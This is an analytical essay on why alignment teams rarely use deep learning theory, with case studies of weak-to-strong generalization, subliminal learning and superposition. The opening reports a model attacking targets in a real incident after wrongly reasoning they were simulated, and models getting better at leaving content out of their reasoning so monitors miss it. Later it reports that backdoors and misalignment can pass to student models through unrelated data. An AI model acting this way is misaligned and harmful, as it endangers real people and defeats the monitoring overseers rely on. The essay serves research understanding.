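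Awareness can also make behavior worse. UK AISI researchers re-created the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real, as it did during a real attack.

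Empirical researchers can respond by suppressing a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic's auditors did with Sonnet 4.5, or by making tests more realistic. They can also rely more on monitoring models in real use, where a failure counts whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

Monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. One is that models need to write out difficult reasoning, which a monitor can then read. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that 凤凰网科技 describes as taking a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out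 of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

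## Cases that tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for the gap has examples in its favor, so it helps to check all of them against the same cases. They differ in which theoretical results they predict people will use.

| Explanation | People should use a result more when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Theory arrives late | it has been available for longer | old results that nobody uses and new ones that spread at once |
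| Theory is too idealized | its assumptions are closer to real models | use of very unrealistic theory |
| Theory explains after the fact | it has correctly predicted something new | confirmed predictions that nobody uses |
| Incentives differ | one group works on both the theory and its use | quick use of outsiders' results |
| Theory works at the wrong level | it can compute what the user wants to know | direct answers that nobody uses |
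| Practice can do without theory | trial and error is too expensive or cannot work | use of theory where testing is cheap |

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Developers align models partly with human judgments, which will become less reliable as models do work that people can't check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this worry into an experiment at OpenAI. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. The team fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

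$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The team then added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. The worst results came from reward modeling, where students usually recovered about 10%. Reward modeling is the only one of the three settings that is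 itself part of alignment training.

Burns and colleagues warned that the real problem may be harder, because future models may predict human behavior well enough to imitate human errors easily. Today's strong models were also pretrained on many human-level answers, whereas nobody can supply superhuman ones.

This was a question theorists could work with, because it asks only when a function fitted to wrong labels ends up closer to the truth than the labels are. Two groups of academic theorists published answers in May 2024, five months after the experiment. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it still disagrees with the teacher after training. They call this disagreement the misfit. With every quantity measured as an average squared difference,

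$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point, with similar functions close together. The points the student can reach form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside. All linear functions of a fixed representation form such a set. Training takes the student to the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the theorem assumes that the truth is also in the set. At the student's point, the angle between the direction of the teacher and the direction of the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step toward the truth would stay in the set and bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already as close as it can get. By Pythagoras's theorem,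 the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

This is attractive for safety because anyone can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. If the assumptions held, a team could prove that a model had improved on its human supervisors at questions no human can answer. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit.

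The weak point is the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which it can't. The teacher's answers contain a component that the student can't represent, so the student drops it, leaving a misfit of 1. Dropping the component raises the squared error by 1 if it was correct and lowers the error by 3 if it was wrong. Without correct labels, no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two cases. Li and Cai prove that a limited number of correct labels can distinguish them, and that the number needed to choose among several teachers doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. But they assume a student whose outputs depend linearly on its training labels, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

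The other early answer has a similar difficulty. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly. But suppose the student gives similar answers to similar texts, and most of the reviews the teacher gets wrong resemble reviews it gets right. The student then can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making new ones on the similar reviews, so the best fit to the teacher's labels corrects some of the teacher's mistakes. An earlier bound did not account for this correction. For a teacher that was wrong on 20% of the reviews it labeled, it allowed the student to be wrong on 64% of them. Lang and colleagues show how to check their condition on a finite dataset, but the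 check requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are right, and a supervisor of superhuman models would not know that.

Theorists then removed restrictions one at a time. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the misfit theorem from numerical predictions to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gave related bounds that need neither a convex set nor a student that can represent the truth. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allowed the student to learn features over many training steps. They proved that the student can identify the right feature using roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples, where $s$ is the dimension of the part of its representation that pretraining has tied to the task. Their student is a two-layer network whose neurons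 are sorted by task in advance, and they tested the result only on synthetic data.

In a 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing answers out of the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. None of the four was based on the misfit theorem. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this study and the 2023 experiment, so a lack of interest in the question probably doesn't explain the theory's absence.

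Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that its agents recovered 97% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences, while the best human-tuned method recovered 23%. The agents took five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. One of their ideas was to keep the examples whose neighbors in the strong model's representation had the same weak label. This idea resembles the use of neighborhoods in Lang and colleagues' theory, though the agents may have found it independently. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

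Safety researchers had therefore adopted the experiment and its measure of success, but not the theorems. Anthropic later extended the approach by having Claude train models to do better on several public benchmarks. Agents can search this way only when someone has the correct answers to score them against. The theory was meant to help when nobody has those answers, but so far its guarantees depend on assumptions that people can't check without them.

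### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and co-authors reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through unrelated data. The team included Owain Evans and Jan Betley, who had reported emergent misalignment five months earlier. In the basic experiment, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a teacher model gets an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues number sequences. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and the team also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Misalignment can spread the same way, so a developer who removes every harmful answer from a teacher's output may still produce a harmful student.

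The team also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small gradient step, $\Delta_T$, that lowers its loss on some task. On any input at all, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The student has not moved yet, so its output differs from the teacher's by that same amount. If it now takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

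$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two steps together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, and $\Delta_T$ points down the slope of the teacher's loss, so the student's step can't raise that loss as long as both steps are small. If the teacher's output changed at all on the chosen input, the student's step lowers the loss.

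In a network with two parameters, the teacher's step might move them by 0.3 and 0.1. If the output on some unrelated input rises one-for-one with the first parameter and falls one-for-one with the second, the teacher's output goes up by 0.2. With $\eta = 0.5$, imitating this moves the student's parameters by 0.1 and −0.1. The second parameter moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the two steps is positive, $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, so the student still moves toward what the teacher learned.

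The inputs need not be related to the task, but the proof requires the student and teacher to start with the same parameters. A student that started with different parameters would respond to the inputs differently, and its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the task, so the formula would no longer contain the square.

The theorem gives the direction of the first step but not its size, and it doesn't cover later steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens in later steps, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had three spare outputs that were not used in training the teacher. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match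 the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label during training, but it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's gradient pointed slightly toward learning digits on 78% of steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the effect added up over about 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed toward learning digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Others had proposed a milder remedy that keeps the student close to its starting behavior early in training, but it still left accuracy at 49%.

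Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, expressed the same mechanism with a version of the neural tangent kernel, a tool from the lazy limit. Their analysis also explains why, in the digit experiment, more spare outputs help the student and noise works better than real images. They treat shared initialization as a strict requirement. That may be right for their small network, but the requirement turned out to be less strict for language models.

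In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small language models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did, then measured how much more probable the animal had become in those students' answers.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
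|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The theorem applies directly only to the top row, because models pretrained on data in a different order have different parameters when fine-tuning starts. Transfer was by far the strongest in that row, as expected, but it also occurred in the other rows, so some other mechanism must contribute. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, the random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer.

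Other researchers have proposed several mechanisms. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), one is that the signal is concentrated at a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Another is that certain words and numbers are linked inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer without it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that researchers debate whether the experiments share a mechanism.

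A safety team could draw a simple rule from the theorem: don't train a student on the outputs of a suspect teacher that started from the same base model. This could make distillation (training one model to imitate another) less effective, since it often works better when the student starts from parameters derived from the teacher's. The rule would also only reduce the risk, not remove it. No developer appears to have announced such a rule. The need for one may be growing, because Tang and colleagues found that traits transfer more consistently when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, a method that developers increasingly use after pretraining. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can also transfer, though the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

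### Toy models of superposition

The case with the most visible use began with much simpler networks. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and co-authors at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which asked how a network could represent more concepts than it has units. Their toy network squeezes a list of concepts, $x$, into a smaller number of units and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

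ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network has one unit for two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network recovers either concept perfectly when it appears alone, but when both are present they cancel and the network recovers neither. If each concept appears independently 1% of the time, both appear together once in 10,000 inputs, for an average squared error of 0.0002. A network that used its unit only for the first concept would miss the second 1% of the time, for an error of about 0.01. Sharing the unit therefore reduces the error by a factor of about fifty, provided the concepts are rare.

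If real networks do this, looking at single units will not reveal their concepts, but a method that looks for rarely active directions might. A sparse autoencoder does so by rewriting a model's internal activity, $h$, as a sum of many candidate features $f_i$, most of them zero at any moment. It learns the features by minimizing

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the activity rebuilt from the features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. In 2023, Anthropic and an independent group both applied the method to language models. The toy model doesn't deserve all the credit, since neuroscientists had used a similar technique on images in the 1990s. It did give interpretability researchers a reason to expect the technique to work on networks.

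Researchers have since used these tools on questions that safety teams ask. OpenAI's team, for example, found a feature behind some emergent misalignment. In the comments under *Quick Paper Review*, Chan called the toy models "arguably" more productive than all of deep learning theory. Chan added that the tools did not come from the more mathematical work on how networks compute in superposition.

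Later results were less impressive. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, more elaborate tools did no better than a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders mostly disappointed Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The toy model shows why a network might pack concepts together, but it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will recover the ones an auditor needs, even if the autoencoder finds many interpretable features.

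### Comparing the cases

The table adds the maximal update parameterization (μP), which is the rule for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones, and non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Case | Published | Realistic? | Prediction confirmed? | Same group did theory and application? | Answers the user's question? | Testing a poor substitute? | Used? |
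|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to train models |
| Toy models of superposition | 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, with doubts |
| Non-vacuous bounds | 2023–24 | Yes | Little | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Weak-to-strong theorems | 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Not yet | No sign of it |
| Subliminal learning theorem | 2025 | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No sign of it |

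These cases seem to count against the view that theory arrives late. The two results in use are also the two oldest, but researchers turned both into working methods within about a year. The bounds and the weak-to-strong theorems have been around for longer than a year, and neither is in use. The people best placed to use the weak-to-strong theorems had two years to try them before running their study with AI agents. The subliminal learning theorem is only 17 months old and may still come into use.

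Of the explanations, lack of realism fits these cases worst. The most realistic theory in the table, which covers language models that Meta released, has no visible use in alignment. Theories of infinitely wide networks and of networks with a handful of units both led to something people use. These cases don't rule out the narrower complaint that a simplification can remove the quantity people care about.

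Successful prediction doesn't seem to be enough to change practice either. Experiments confirmed that the misfit matched the gain and that students inherited far more from teachers built on the same model, yet neither result appears to have changed a safety team's procedures. The toy models led to a tool even though they didn't predict any particular number about a large model.

The claim that practice can do without theory fits μP well, since a laboratory can't afford to tune its largest model by trial and error. It also fits the weak-to-strong case for now, because the agents improved their methods by testing them against correct answers. If the claim is right, interest in the theorems should rise once developers have to supervise work they can't check against correct answers.

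The incentive and level-of-description explanations fit the cases best, but they are hard to tell apart because in both successful cases, people who developed the theory also worked on its application and chose a question it could help with. The subliminal learning theorem counts somewhat against the incentive explanation, because safety researchers proved it themselves and still produced no procedure that teams visibly use. The weak-to-strong case counts against it more. Academic theorists took up a safety team's question within months, so their incentives didn't stop them, but their answers depended on something a safety team could not check.

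An outside group could distinguish the two explanations by proving a result that a safety team can compute and test, such as a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training. If teams adopted it quickly, the level of the question would have been the main obstacle. If they ignored it until someone inside a company redid the work, incentives would look more important. The opposite experiment would put theorists inside a safety team and leave them working on average loss. We would expect the team to start using their results if incentives are the problem, but not if the level of the question is.

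Two other pairs of explanations overlap. Lack of realism and being at the wrong level both predict that nobody will use the current weak-to-strong theorems. Theorists could extend the misfit theorem to full transformers but still assume the student can represent the truth. Or they could keep simple linear students and work out how few correct labels would do instead, as Li and Cai have begun to. If safety teams took up only the first kind of result, lack of realism would have been the obstacle. If they took up only the second, the level would have been. Lateness and lack of need also both predict that few teams will use the subliminal learning theorem today. If lateness is the reason, use should grow steadily as the theory matures. If teams don't need the theorem, use should stay low until a trait slips past their tests.

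Five cases can't settle which explanation is right. Two cases chosen at random from the five would be the two in use one time in ten. If six explanations each amounted to an independent random choice, there would be a 47% chance that at least one matched perfectly. It is also easier to judge whether a theory answers the user's question after seeing whether anyone used it. Companies may be using some of these results privately, which would change the last column. The selection is biased too, because people remember results that had some influence or caused an argument. The table omits hundreds of theorems that did neither, and including them could favor a different explanation.
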